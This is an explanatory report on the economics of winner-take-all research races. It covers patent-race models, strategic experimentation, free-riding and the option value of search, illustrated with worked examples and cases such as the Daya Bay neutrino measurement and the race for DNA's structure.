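# Free-riding and underinvestment in winner-take-all research races

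## What a winner-take-all research race is, and what counts as too little effort

A winner-take-all research race is a competition in which several researchers, laboratories or firms pursue the same discovery and only the first to make it receives the reward. Patents create such races in industry, and the custom of crediting the first discoverer creates them in science. Since the late 1970s, economists have asked whether contestants put in too much or too little effort, given the discovery's value to society as a whole. Too little effort in this sense is underinvestment. One possible cause is free-riding, in which a researcher cuts her own effort because she benefits from the effort of others.

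### A race for priority

In early 2012 five teams of physicists were trying to measure θ13, the last unmeasured of the three angles that describe how neutrinos, nearly massless particles, change from one type into another. No one knew whether it was large enough to detect. *Key Neutrino Measurement Signals China's Rise* (2012), a *Science* magazine article reposted by Beijing's Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP), describes how the team at the Daya Bay nuclear plant in southern China worked through the lunar New Year holiday to get a result first. On 8 March the team announced an angle of 8.8 degrees, give or take 0.8, after only 55 days of data. The team was also lucky that the angle was large enough to measure so quickly. According to Physics Today's *Reactor experiment reveals neutrino oscillations third mixing angle*, the detectors could have found a signal about a ninth as strong,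 given three years of data.

The rivals were close. T2K in Japan, MINOS in the United States and Double Chooz in France had already reported less precise results. RENO in South Korea took data until 26 March, eighteen days after Daya Bay's announcement, and saw the same effect at 4.9 standard deviations. In November 2015 the Breakthrough Prize in Fundamental Physics went to five neutrino experiments. Berkeley Lab's *2016 Breakthrough Prize in Physics* (2015) lists Daya Bay among them, but not RENO, MINOS or Double Chooz. The prize did not cleanly separate the winner from its rivals, since it covered neutrino oscillation in general and also went to T2K.

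Such outcomes come from the priority rule, which credits whoever makes a discovery first at the expense of everyone else working towards it, however close they were. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton, quoted in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), held that this recognition is the only property right a scientist has left. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) defends the rule as a way to spread researchers over competing research programmes in the way that benefits society most. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) traces another defence to Dasgupta and Maskin, that the winner usually contributes most of the social gain, so giving the winner most of the reward roughly matches reward to contribution. Neither argument settles whether such races lead researchers to put in the right amount of effort.

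Losers in real scientific races also get more than the winner-take-all rule suggests. Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races in structural biology in which separate teams had solved the structure of the same molecule before either had published. The losing paper still received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the models below give the loser nothing, which fits strictly enforced patents better than citations.

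### The common model

Suppose $N$ researchers pursue one breakthrough, and the first success ends the race for all of them. At each moment researcher $i$ chooses an effort $k_i$ between 0 and 1, at a cost of $ck_i$ per unit of time. Effort, also called investment, can be hours or money.

Nobody knows at the outset whether the breakthrough is possible. If it is, researcher $i$ makes it during a short interval $dt$ with probability $\lambda k_i\,dt$. Her hazard rate, the chance of a breakthrough per unit of time given that none has arrived yet, is $\lambda k_i$. If the breakthrough is impossible, no amount of effort will produce it. The researchers' luck is independent, so the group's hazard rate on a feasible project is $\lambda K$, where $K$ is the sum of their efforts. Economists call this kind of project an exponential bandit. "Bandit" refers to a slot machine whose odds a player learns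 by playing, and "exponential" refers to the distribution of the waiting time.

The winner receives the prize $w$ and the others receive nothing. The social value $v$ is what the breakthrough is worth to everyone together, including the winner. Future gains and costs are discounted at a rate $r$, so one unit at time $t$ is worth $e^{-rt}$ today. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) uses this model without discounting. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) includes the discount rate but uses a different payoff rule.

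Failure carries information. A year of work without a breakthrough is a reason to suspect that there is none to be had. Let $p_0$ be the initial probability that the breakthrough is possible and $A_t$ the total effort that all researchers have put in by time $t$. Bayes' rule then gives the belief after no success:

$$p_t=\frac{p_0e^{-\lambda A_t}}{p_0e^{-\lambda A_t}+1-p_0}.$$

The shared belief $p_t$ that the breakthrough is possible falls while anyone works without success and stays constant when nobody works. If everyone is sure from the start that the breakthrough is possible, $p_t$ stays at 1 because there is nothing to learn about feasibility.

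Write $S_t$ for the probability that nobody has succeeded by time $t$. Researcher $i$'s expected payoff is

$$U_i=\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}S_t\,(p_t\lambda w-c)\,k_i(t)\,dt .$$

The bracket compares the expected gain from a unit of effort at that moment, which is the chance $p_t\lambda$ of winning times the prize, with the cost of that effort. A rival's effort affects researcher $i$ only through $S_t$ and $p_t$. It makes the race more likely to end early, which lowers $S_t$, and its failures make her more pessimistic, which lowers $p_t$.

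### Equilibrium and first-best

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each researcher, such that no researcher can gain by changing only their own plan. These plans need not be good for the group. Much of the literature on experimentation uses a narrower concept, Markov perfect equilibrium, in which effort may depend only on the current state, here the shared belief $p_t$. This excludes threats such as "if you slacked last month, I stop this month".

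The yardstick is the first-best, the effort that a planner would choose to maximise total value minus total cost. The planner's objective looks like the researcher's with $v$ in place of $w$ and the whole group's effort $K$ in place of $k_i$:

$$W=\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}S_t\,(p_t\lambda v-c)\,K(t)\,dt .$$

The solution is simple. A last small dose of effort at belief $p$ costs $c$ per unit and brings an expected gain of $p\lambda v$. Since failure only pushes the belief further down, a planner who stops never has cause to resume, and she stops where the two are equal, at the first-best stopping belief

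$$p^{*}=\frac{c}{\lambda v}.$$

Discounting does not change the threshold belief $p^{*}$, because the cost and the chance of success come at the same instant, but it does determine how fast the work is done. If $r$ is positive, the planner wants any worthwhile work done early, so everybody works at full effort until the belief reaches $p^{*}$ and then stops. Without discounting, only the total amount of effort matters.

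For example, two researchers compete for a prize of 1, $\lambda$ is 1 per year, full effort costs 0.2 per year, and the chance that the breakthrough is possible is one half. If it is possible, a researcher working alone at full effort takes a year on average to make it. At the start, a month of her full effort costs about 0.017 and has a 4 per cent chance of winning the prize, so it is well worth doing. If both work at full effort without success, their belief that the breakthrough is possible falls from 50 to 38 per cent after three months and to 27 per cent after six.

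### Three ways of doing too little

Keller and colleagues distinguish the intensity of experimentation (total effort at a given moment) from its amount (effort summed over the whole search). Without a breakthrough, the amount depends only on the belief at the start and the belief at which the search ends. Researchers can therefore work too slowly but eventually do as much as a planner would want, or work at full speed but quit too soon. A third failure is that too few researchers enter the race.

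The figures below come from applying the formulas above to the two-researcher example, with a social value of 1 (the same as the prize) and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. The first row is the first-best.

| Who works, and how hard | Belief at which they stop | Longest the search can last | Chance of a breakthrough | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, full effort | 0.20 | 8.3 months | 37.5% | 0.158 |
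| Two, half effort | 0.20 | 16.6 months | 37.5% | 0.155 |
| Two, full effort | 0.33 | 4.2 months | 25% | 0.129 |
| One, full effort | 0.20 | 16.6 months | 37.5% | 0.155 |

Working at half speed does little harm here. The breakthrough is as likely as before but comes later, and the loss would grow with the discount rate. Giving up when the belief is still one third does far more harm, because a third of the first-best chance of success disappears for good. This ranking could easily reverse if delay were very harmful, as it might be with a vaccine during an epidemic.

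One researcher at full effort produces the same result as two at half effort, because the hazard rate depends only on their total effort. The number of researchers matters when entry has its own cost. In this example the second researcher adds about 0.003 to total value, so if equipping a second laboratory cost more than that, a planner would leave the project to one. Whether there are too few entrants therefore depends on the cost of entry, and more entrants are not always better. In the model in *Search Contests* (2026), where employers search privately for the best hire, a planner would choose two searchers.

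### Free-riding, hidden effort and hidden results

A researcher with no rivals can still underinvest, so not every shortfall of effort is free-riding. Suppose the breakthrough is worth 2 to society while the prize stays at 1. A planner directing a single researcher would have her continue until the belief fell to 0.1, which takes 26 months and gives a 44 per cent chance of success. Left to herself, she compares her costs with the prize and stops at 0.2, after less than 17 months, which lowers the chance of success to 37.5 per cent. She underinvests because part of the breakthrough's value goes to other people, which is the usual explanation for why markets supply too little basic science.

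Researchers can also be tempted to free-ride without doing too little research. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) shows that researchers with strong reasons to rely on one another's work will still do the first-best amount if the split of rewards between winner and losers offsets the temptation. The temptation to free-ride and the shortfall in effort therefore need separate treatment.

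Researchers' beliefs about the project also depend on whether they can see one another's effort, as well as one another's successes. The formula for the belief contains $A_t$, everyone's effort to date, because a rival's lack of success is evidence against the project only if she has been working. If effort is visible, all researchers draw the same conclusion. If it is hidden, each has to rely on a conjecture about how much the others have worked. In a Nash equilibrium that conjecture is correct, but a researcher who secretly works less than planned is the only one who knows that the lack of success is weaker evidence than it seems. Her rivals grow as pessimistic as if she had followed her plan, whereas if they had seen her idle, they would have stayed hopeful and worked longer.

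Whether contestants see one another's results is separate from whether they see one another's effort. In the contests that Halac and colleagues study, effort is always hidden and the organiser decides whether to announce successes. If she doesn't, a contestant may be working for a prize that somebody else has already secured. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which players see one another's effort but not its results. A rival who persists may have already succeeded, so her persistence can encourage the others. In Keller and colleagues' model, everyone sees both. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's study mostly saw neither, and most of the losers did not learn that they were in a race until near the end of their projects. In the two-researcher example, effort may be visible or hidden, but a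 breakthrough is always public because it ends the race.

### Two opposite predictions

Economists have reached opposite conclusions using the same kind of hazard rate and the same idea of equilibrium. The classic models of patent races predict too much effort. In Loury's 1979 model, as *Search Contests* summarises it, free entry leads to overinvestment. *Distributional Competition* (2026) gives the usual reason: a firm values winning the whole patent, while a planner values only how much sooner the discovery comes than it would have from rivals. The search for the structure of DNA looks like a case of rivalry increasing effort. When the Caltech chemist Linus Pauling sent off a paper with a three-stranded model in early 1953, the head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge let James Watson and Francis Crick work on the problem full-time. According to the Exploratorium's *Pauling*, they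 thought he was six weeks from the right answer, and they found it themselves in four weeks.

Models of strategic experimentation, in which several people test the same uncertain option and learn from one another's results, predict too little effort. Keller and colleagues prove that every Markov perfect equilibrium of their game is inefficient. At some levels of confidence in the option, players do too little even though a planner would want everyone working, and in most of the equilibria they construct the search also ends too soon. In one of their examples, health authorities decide how many patients should receive a new drug that may be no better than a placebo. Each authority can learn from the others' trials, so each is inclined to let the others run them. Pauling's progress had the opposite effect on two people in Cambridge, who went to work full-time.

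## Up-front investment in the classic patent race

The prediction of too much effort goes back to Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). In its model, each of $N$ identical firms makes a single decision, choosing a sum $x$ to spend at the start. This spending gives the firm a hazard rate $h(x)$ until one of the firms succeeds. If a rival wins, even soon afterward, the firm gets none of the money back. A laboratory or a particle detector works roughly like this, since much of the money is spent before the first result. All the firms know that the breakthrough is possible and are uncertain only about when it will come and which firm will make it.

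A larger budget always gives a higher hazard rate. Returns may increase when the budget is small, because half a laboratory can be much less than half as productive as a whole one, but beyond some size each additional unit of money adds less than the one before.

### The firm's calculation and the planner's

Let $a$ be the total hazard rate of a firm's rivals. The chance that nobody has succeeded by time $t$ is $e^{-(a+h)t}$, so the firm's expected payoff is

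$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}e^{-(a+h)t}\,h\,w\,dt-x=\frac{h(x)\,w}{r+a+h(x)}-x .$$

Without discounting the fraction would be $h/(a+h)$, the firm's chance of winning, times the prize. Discounting adds $r$ to the denominator, which has the same effect as one more rival with hazard rate $r$. The firm takes $a$ as given and spends until the last unit of money brings back exactly one unit:

$$\frac{h'(x)\,w\,(r+a)}{(r+a+h)^2}=1 .$$

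A planner who sets the same budget for all $N$ firms maximises $Nhv/(r+Nh)-Nx$. Her condition is

$$\frac{h'(x)\,v\,r}{(r+Nh)^2}=1 .$$

In equilibrium the rivals' hazard rate $a$ equals $(N-1)h$, so the two denominators are the same. If the prize equals the social value, the conditions differ only in that the firm has $r+a$ where the planner has $r$. At any common budget, the last unit of money is therefore worth $(r+a)/r$ times as much to the firm as to society, so the firm spends more than the planner would.

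The extra $a$ comes from business stealing. A rival with hazard rate $h$ expects to collect $hw/(r+Nh)$. When one firm raises its own hazard rate slightly, its rivals' combined expected winnings fall by $aw/(r+Nh)^2$ per unit of increase, which equals the gap between the firm's marginal gain and society's.

Suppose $h(x)=\sqrt{2x}$, so that doubling the hazard rate takes four times the investment. A firm that invests 0.02 then has a hazard rate of 0.2 a year, which means an average wait of five years if it works alone. The prize and the social value are both 1, and the discount rate is again 10 per cent a year. Solving the two conditions gives the following results.

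| Firms | Who sets the budgets | Spending per firm | Average wait | Total value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Firm or planner | 0.080 | 30 months | 0.72 |
| Two | Planner | 0.034 | 23 months | 0.77 |
| Two | Racing firms | 0.124 | 12 months | 0.66 |
| Five | Planner | 0.011 | 16 months | 0.83 |
| Five | Racing firms | 0.077 | 6 months | 0.57 |

Two racing firms get the breakthrough in about half the time the planner would take, but each spends nearly four times as much as the planner would allow. The extra speed is worth 0.07 but costs 0.18. Society would do better with a single firm and no race.

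### When the prize is smaller than the social value

Loury's comparison sets aside any gap between private and social benefits, and that is its most doubtful premise. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that works through the early models, thinks it reasonable to suppose that the social value is the larger of the two, because a monopolist with a patent restricts the use of the invention. Putting the two conditions side by side shows how large the gap has to be. Firms overinvest as long as

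$$\frac{v}{w}<1+\frac{a}{r}.$$

In the example with two racing firms, the rival's hazard rate is about 0.5 a year and the discount rate is 0.1, so the firms underinvest only if the breakthrough's social value exceeds six times the prize. This makes overinvestment hard to avoid. But if the rivals' combined hazard rate is only 0.05 a year, meaning they would take twenty years on average, the firms underinvest once the social value exceeds one and a half times the prize. A firm without rivals has $a=0$ and, like the lone researcher earlier, underinvests whenever the prize is less than the social value.

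Racing therefore offsets some of the underinvestment caused by a prize that is too small, but it leads to overinvestment when rivals are fast. Whether a field has too much or too little research depends on quantities that differ greatly between, for example, a drug that five companies expect to finish within three years and a basic science question whose answer may be decades away and will benefit nearly everyone. The inequality also assumes that losers get nothing. If losers keep something, rivals can take less from them, which weakens the motive to overspend.

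### Too many firms, and too small

Loury finds that once there are at least two firms, an additional rival makes each firm spend less by lowering its chance of winning. Total spending still rises, provided that firms do not overreact to one another's budgets, and the breakthrough comes sooner on average. In the table, five firms spend a total of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for two.

The number of firms that enter depends on the returns to small budgets. If returns diminish from the first unit of money, every newcomer can still expect a profit and entry never stops. In the example above, an unlimited number of firms would together spend half the prize. If small laboratories are inefficient, or if each has to pay a fixed cost to open, entry stops when expected profits reach zero. When $w=v$, the firms' combined profits equal the total value of the breakthrough minus its total cost, so at zero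 profit the race costs as much as the breakthrough is worth.

Loury's firms are also too small in this case. Each invests less than the amount that would maximize its hazard rate per unit of money, a result known as excess capacity. Vickers explains this by noting that each firm's payoff has the same form as that of a firm in an oligopoly. Hazard rate plays the role of output, and its price is $w/(r+H)$, where $H$ is the total hazard rate of all firms. The price falls as firms supply more, so each firm holds back a little to keep the price up.

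*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) compares free entry with a planner who chooses the number and size of laboratories. In Vickers's account of the model, each firm ignores its own effect on the total hazard rate $H$ and so has no reason to hold back. Every laboratory therefore works at the efficient scale, and only their number can be inefficient. If $\kappa$ is the lowest cost of a unit of hazard rate, firms enter until $w/(r+H)=\kappa$, whereas the planner stops where $vr/(r+H)^2=\kappa$. If $w=v$, the market always has too many laboratories. If the social value exceeds the prize, it may have too many or too few, depending on the earlier inequality with $H$ in place of $a$.

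Later summaries have tended to drop this ambiguity. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) lists Dasgupta and Stiglitz's 1980 paper with Loury's as showing that research spending is socially excessive. In their abstract, Dasgupta and Stiglitz write more cautiously that competition in research raises innovation, "possibly beyond the socially optimal level". They add that the market may produce research that is too fast and takes too few risks, so their concern is with the kind of research as well as the amount.

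These results also assume that each firm's luck is independent, an assumption Vickers relaxes. Two laboratories that try the same approach tend to succeed or fail together. If their luck is perfectly correlated, adding a second laboratory with the same budget as the first does not shorten the wait for the invention, while a firm that spends slightly more than its rival is sure to win. In every version of the model that Vickers tries with free entry, higher correlation leaves fewer firms in the race, each spending more.

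### Choosing the whole distribution of breakthrough times

In Loury's model, firms can only raise or lower a constant hazard rate. Real research directors have more options, such as a steady programme that is about equally likely to succeed in any year, or a long shot that will succeed early or never. The model's overinvestment result might come from restricting every firm to the same kind of project.

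*Distributional Competition* lets each firm choose a curve $F(t)$ of any shape, where $F(t)$ is its probability of having succeeded by date $t$. The firm may leave some probability of never succeeding. The cost depends on the whole curve. Extra probability of success in the first year also raises the probability of having succeeded by every later date, so the cost of that extra probability includes the cost of those later increases. In a symmetric equilibrium, no firm has a positive probability of succeeding at any single instant, because its rivals could aim just before it and take the prize.

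The firm's gain from a success at date $t$ is

$$e^{-rt}\,(1-F(t))^{N-1},$$

the discounted prize times the chance that none of the other firms got there earlier. The planner subtracts from this the expected discounted value of the breakthrough that a rival would have made later. The theorem that follows is stronger than a statement about averages. By every date, a firm in equilibrium is at least as likely to have succeeded as the planner would want it to be.

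Overinvestment therefore does not depend on a constant hazard rate or on firms choosing only a budget. The theorem still assumes, as Loury does, that the prize equals the social value, luck is independent, losers get nothing and the number of firms is fixed. It also requires the planner to give every firm the same distribution. She might do better by assigning a long shot to one laboratory and a steady programme to another, but the theorem does not cover that case.

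### Why watching a rival changes nothing

A firm that chooses its investment once, at the start, cannot respond to its rivals. *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets firms adjust their effort throughout the race. Each firm chooses how fast to accumulate knowledge, and faster progress costs disproportionately more. The probability that a stock of knowledge $z$ is enough for success is $1-e^{-\lambda z}$. If no firm has succeeded by a fixed date, they all give up. A firm's plan may depend on the date and on every firm's accumulated knowledge, so a firm could in principle speed up when it falls behind or slow down when it is ahead.

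In equilibrium, each firm's effort depends only on the date, whatever its rivals have done. This is because the exponential distribution is memoryless, so an extra unit of knowledge is equally likely to bring the breakthrough however much the firm already has. If past effort has not already ended the race, it does not make success more likely now. In Reinganum's equations, accumulated knowledge affects a firm's choice only through the chance that the race is still running. That chance multiplies both the gain from further effort and its cost, so it cancels.

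In a memoryless race, a firm that could observe its rivals' budgets would behave exactly like one that could not. If a rival secretly idled last month, every firm's chance of success this month is the same as if the rival had worked. Hidden effort therefore cannot by itself cause underinvestment in such a race.

Visible effort could reduce spending. In a race with no final date, firms that see one another's budgets might all keep to a slow pace under the threat that everyone will spend heavily as soon as one of them speeds up. Markov perfect equilibrium rules out such arrangements, but if they were possible, hiding effort would undermine them and raise spending.

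Some other features of Reinganum's model are less robust. Effort rises over time, but Vickers traces this to an odd assumption that firms discount their costs but not the prize. When he discounts both and removes the final date, effort is constant. Each firm also works harder when it has more rivals, whereas Loury found the opposite. The results differ because in Reinganum's model, as in Lee and Wilde's 1980 version of the race, a firm stops spending when any firm wins.

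Memorylessness is a strong assumption, and Reinganum warns that the result will not carry over to other distributions. Vickers argues that memoryless models are not, properly speaking, models of races, because past efforts matter in a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* studies firms whose hazard rate depends on their accumulated experience. If two such firms would both lose money by competing until one of them made the discovery, an arbitrarily small head start is enough to keep the follower out. In this setting, it matters a great deal which firms can observe their rivals.

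### Private and shared knowledge

The 1982 model assumes that each firm keeps its findings to itself. Reinganum's *Dynamic games of innovation* (1981) assumes instead that findings are a public good that every firm can use. Dosis and Muthoo summarize the two papers as showing too much research when knowledge is private and too little when it is shared. This summary goes beyond what the 1982 paper proves, because that paper has no social planner to compare the firms with, but the logic is easy to reproduce in Loury's simpler setting.

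Suppose that whatever one firm learns immediately helps all of them equally. Each firm then wins with probability $1/N$ no matter how much it spends, and its payoff is

$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{wH}{r+H}-x .$$

Spending more still raises the total hazard rate $H$, and the planner also values research only for raising $H$. But the firm collects only $1/N$ of the gain. With $w=v$ and two firms, each counts only half the social value of its last unit of spending, and with five firms a fifth. A firm cannot gain at its rivals' expense, because its research improves their chances as much as its own. This is pure free-riding, in a race where the winner takes everything and the prize equals the social value of the discovery.

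When knowledge is private, by contrast, the firm overvalues the last unit of money it invests by the factor $(r+a)/r$. Most research produces some findings that are published and others that are kept secret, so whether the firm overvalues or undervalues that money depends partly on how much becomes public.

### A known hazard rate

All of these models also assume that firms know how likely their investment is to succeed. Reinganum allows that the probabilities may be only a guess that all the firms share, and interprets the final date as the moment when they conclude that the innovation is infeasible and quit. Until then, though, failure doesn't make them more pessimistic.

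The physicists looking for θ13 were in a different position because feasibility was in doubt. In that case, failed past effort lowers the shared belief $p_t$ that the project is feasible, so a firm has a reason to want to know what its rivals have been doing.

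## The option value of continued search

In Loury's model, firms spend all their money before the race starts. That fits a new laboratory building, but not salaries or computing time, which a team can stop paying for once a rival has announced the result. *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) therefore changes one assumption by having each firm pay a running cost until the first firm succeeds, in addition to any fixed sum at the start.

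The change gives a researcher a reason to hold back. If she makes the breakthrough today, she collects the prize but gives up her chance of winning it later. The value of that chance is the option value of continued search.

### What a success costs the winner

Let $U$ be the value to one researcher of still being in the race with no breakthrough yet. Her effort $k$ costs $c(k)$ per unit of time, and her rivals' combined hazard rate is $a$. Over a short interval she pays her running cost. With probability $\lambda k\,dt$ she wins, which brings her $w$ and takes away $U$. With probability $a\,dt$ a rival wins, and she simply loses $U$. In equilibrium the expected return per unit of time must equal the interest on $U$:

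$$rU=\lambda k(w-U)-c(k)-aU,\qquad\text{so}\qquad U=\frac{\lambda k w-c(k)}{r+a+\lambda k}.$$

The second expression is Loury's payoff with the cost moved into the numerator. The researcher's expected cost now falls when her rivals work harder, because the race ends sooner and she stops spending. *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022), a mathematical paper that treats Lee and Wilde's race as a single turn in a longer tug-of-war, gives the version without discounting. If two players' hazard rates are $x$ and $y$, the race lasts $1/(x+y)$ on average, and the first player's expected cost is $c(x)/(x+y)$.

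The researcher raises her effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in:

$$c'(k)=\lambda\,(w-U).$$

Without the option she would set her marginal cost equal to $\lambda w$, so the option lowers her effort. She holds back because of her own later chances, which are best when she has no rivals, so this is not free-riding.

A planner reasons in the same way about the whole group. If $W$ is the value to all racers together of having the breakthrough still to come, she sets

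$$c'(k)=\lambda\,(v-W).$$

Suppose the prize equals the social value of a breakthrough. To calculate the net gain from a breakthrough, the planner subtracts $W$, the social value of continued search, while each researcher subtracts only $U$, its value to her. With $N$ researchers, $W$ is at least $N$ times $U$. A breakthrough ends the race for everyone, but each researcher ignores the others' loss and so works too hard.

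### Two racers and a planner

Suppose effort $k$ costs $k^2/2$ per year, so its marginal cost is $k$. With two racers, $\lambda=1$, $r=0.1$ and $w=v=1$, the equations above reduce to $1.5k^2-0.9k-0.1=0$ for the equilibrium and $k^2+0.1k-0.1=0$ for the planner.

| Researchers | Who decides | Effort of each | Average wait | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Researcher or planner | 0.36 | 33 months | 0.64 |
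| Two | Planner | 0.27 | 22 months | 0.73 |
| Two | Racers | 0.70 | 9 months | 0.61 |
| Two | Racers who ignore the option | 1.00 | 6 months | 0.48 |
| Five | Planner | 0.18 | 13 months | 0.82 |
| Five | Racers | 0.89 | 3 months | 0.54 |

The planner chooses a slow pace because it lowers the total cost of the breakthrough. Two researchers who each work at effort $k$ together spend $k^2$ a year and take $1/(2k)$ years on average, so the breakthrough costs them $k/2$ before discounting. Halving their effort doubles the average wait and halves this cost. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, reducing effort saves more than the delay loses until effort falls to about 0.27, which is the planner's choice. On average, the racing pair succeeds more than a year earlier than the planner's pair, which is worth about 0.09, but spends an extra 0.21 to do so.

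If racers ignored the value of the option to keep searching, each would work at 1. Taking it into account lowers each racer's effort to 0.70, which removes about two-fifths of the excess over the first-best. Effort falls no further because each racer considers only the value of their own place in the race, which is 0.30, while the two places together would be worth 0.73 if a planner controlled both.

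A lone researcher's effort is 0.36, and it nearly doubles when one rival enters. Because the rival may win at any moment, the value of her place in the race falls from 0.64 to 0.30, and she has less reason to preserve it. Lee and Wilde prove that effort rises with rivalry in general. As in Loury's race, a rival lowers each researcher's chance of winning, but in their model the rival also makes continued search less valuable, and this second effect is stronger. The rush in Cambridge after Pauling's paper fits this account, since a team that expects to be beaten soon has little to gain from searching slowly.

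Loury's finding that firms are too small also disappears. If $x$ is a firm's running cost and $h(x)$ the hazard rate it buys, the firm's expected profit in Lee and Wilde's equilibrium works out at

$$\frac{h-xh'}{(r+a)\,h'}$$

minus the fixed sum. A firm can break even only if $h/x$ is at least $h'$, which puts it at or beyond the size where money buys the most hazard rate per unit. Loury's other two conclusions survive: a fixed number of firms each invest too much, and free entry brings in too many firms.

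### How much more than the prize

Now let the breakthrough be worth more to society than to the winner. Society gains from a little more effort by everyone, starting from the equilibrium, if

$$v>w+\frac{(N-1)\,\bigl(\lambda k w-c(k)\bigr)}{r},$$

where $k$ is the equilibrium effort. The bracket is what one rival expects to win per year, less her running cost. The corresponding condition for Loury's race has no such deduction, because his losers have already spent their money. Lee and Wilde's losers are at least spared the rest of their costs, so a winner does them less harm.

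In the example, a racer at effort 0.70 expects to win 0.70 a year and spends 0.24. The difference of about 0.45, divided by the interest rate, is 4.5. With the prize held at 1, the two racers therefore do too little only if the social value exceeds about 5.5. The planner would want an effort of 0.5 from each at a social value of 3, well below the 0.70 they supply, and 0.95 at a social value of 10, which is more than they supply.

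As in Loury's race, the threshold is much lower when rivals are slow. If effort were a tenth as productive ($\lambda=0.1$) and all else were equal, each racer's effort would be about 0.1, the pair would take 50 years on average to succeed, and the threshold would fall to 1.05.

Few fields have direct measurements of either side of this inequality. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites a 2013 estimate by Bloom and colleagues that innovation brings society about twice the return it brings the innovator, after business stealing is subtracted from the benefits that spill over to others. On average, the gap between $v$ and $w$ seems to outweigh the stealing, but there could still be overinvestment in the few industries where several firms are close to the same result.

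### When the two effects cancel

The option to keep searching changes the racers' effort only because spreading effort over time lowers its total cost. If effort $k$ costs $k^2/2$ per month, two months at half effort cost half as much as one month at full effort and give the same chance of success. If cost is proportional to effort, as in the model that opened this report, spreading effort out saves nothing.

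Let a unit of effort cost $c$, and let the researcher know that the breakthrough is possible. If she works at full effort from now on, the net gain from her effort at this moment is

$$\lambda(w-U)-c=(\lambda w-c)\,\frac{r+a}{r+a+\lambda}.$$

The net gain from working now rather than later is never negative for a project worth doing. It is zero for a researcher who has no rival and does not discount the future. Suppose her success rate is $\lambda=1$ per year, effort costs $c=0.2$ per year and the prize is $w=1$. She expects to work for a year at a cost of 0.2, so her place in the race is worth 0.8. Success today would give her 1 instead, a gain of 0.2, which equals the expected cost of the effort needed to succeed. If she postpones an hour's work, she loses that hour's chance of success but keeps the same chance at the same cost for later, so she does not care when she works.

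A racer who is otherwise indifferent between working now and later prefers to work now if she has a rival or faces a positive interest rate, because waiting may let the rival win or delay the prize. Each racer then works as hard as she can. The planner would choose the same effort, so the race has no excess effort to correct.

Halac and colleagues find the same cancellation when nobody knows whether the breakthrough is possible. A contestant who idles for a moment gives up the chance of succeeding then, but she also avoids a failure that would have made her more pessimistic, so her later effort is worth more to her. The two effects cancel if the reward for success stays constant. In their model, which has linear costs and no discounting, a race with public successes reaches the first-best if and only if the prize equals the breakthrough's social value.

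Much therefore depends on how cost changes with effort. Salaried hours within a normal week cost nearly the same per unit. Hiring in a hurry or running a laboratory through the night costs more per unit, and Lee and Wilde's model fits those cases better. The cancellation also fails if the reward changes over time. A rising reward, for example, makes it worthwhile to postpone effort.

### The option value of experimentation

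The option value of continued search lowers effort. The literature on uncertain projects also uses "option value" for an effect that raises it, the option value of experimentation. A doctor who tries a new drug can keep prescribing it if it works and return to the old one if it doesn't, so the first trials are worth more than their immediate results. The option value of experimentation is absent from a race for one breakthrough, because a success there leaves nothing further to exploit.

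Thomas (2011), in *Experimentation with Congestion*, measures this option by comparing two stopping beliefs. A player has a risky project that, if good, pays 1 at random moments, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, and if bad pays nothing. She can give it up for a safe income of $s$ a year. A myopic player, who looks only at current income, gives up when her belief that the project is good reaches $s/\lambda$. A player with discount rate $r$ holds on until

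$$\frac{s\,r}{\lambda\,(r+\lambda-s)} .$$

With $\lambda=1$, $s=0.5$ and $r=0.1$, the myopic player quits at a belief of 0.5 and the patient player at 0.083. The difference is due entirely to the option value of continued search.

Thomas then adds a rival. Each player has her own risky project, but only one can take the safe position, and whoever takes it keeps it. Thomas compares this with a firm deciding whether to develop a new technology or rely on a proven method in a market that can support only one producer. The projects are independent, so neither player can learn about her own from the other's results.

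A planner would make the players experiment for longer than a lone player would, because the first to take the safe position deprives the other of a fallback. In the example, if both start with the same belief, she would have them continue until it fell to about 0.048. The players themselves stop at 0.5, as they would if they were myopic, so rivalry eliminates the option value of experimentation. Below 0.5, each would rather have the safe income for good than be left with the risky project for good. Each therefore wants to switch just before the other, which moves the planned switch earlier until it reaches the point where neither minds being left with the risky project.

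The loss is smaller when the two players start with different beliefs. The more pessimistic player then takes the safe position, and she can wait until the other's belief has fallen to 0.5, when her own is even lower. But she always stops earlier than the planner would like.

Here, business stealing causes underinvestment in research without any free-riding. The players compete for the fallback, so each rushes to abandon research. In Lee and Wilde's race, they compete for the breakthrough, and the same disregard for the other's position makes them rush into research.

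The result also depends on the move being final. If a player can return to her risky project, the more optimistic player may take the safe position for a time to force the other to keep experimenting, hoping that the other's success will remove the competition. Thomas (2021), in *Strategic Experimentation with Congestion*, calls the resulting gain a strategic option value and finds that it makes the safe position more attractive than it would be without a competitor. Ozdenoren, Hoppe-Wewetzer and Katsenos, in *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption*, also find that competition reduces experimentation in a game where two players decide when to stop, though sharing results can sometimes increase it.

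### The option to delay

A firm that has not yet started its research can also wait to see whether the prize becomes more valuable. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) studies two firms that can each enter a winner-take-all patent race by paying a set-up cost they cannot recover, followed by a running cost until one of them succeeds. The patent's value rises and falls at random, and everyone can observe it. Waiting is valuable because a firm that waits can avoid paying the set-up cost for a patent that turns out to be worth little.

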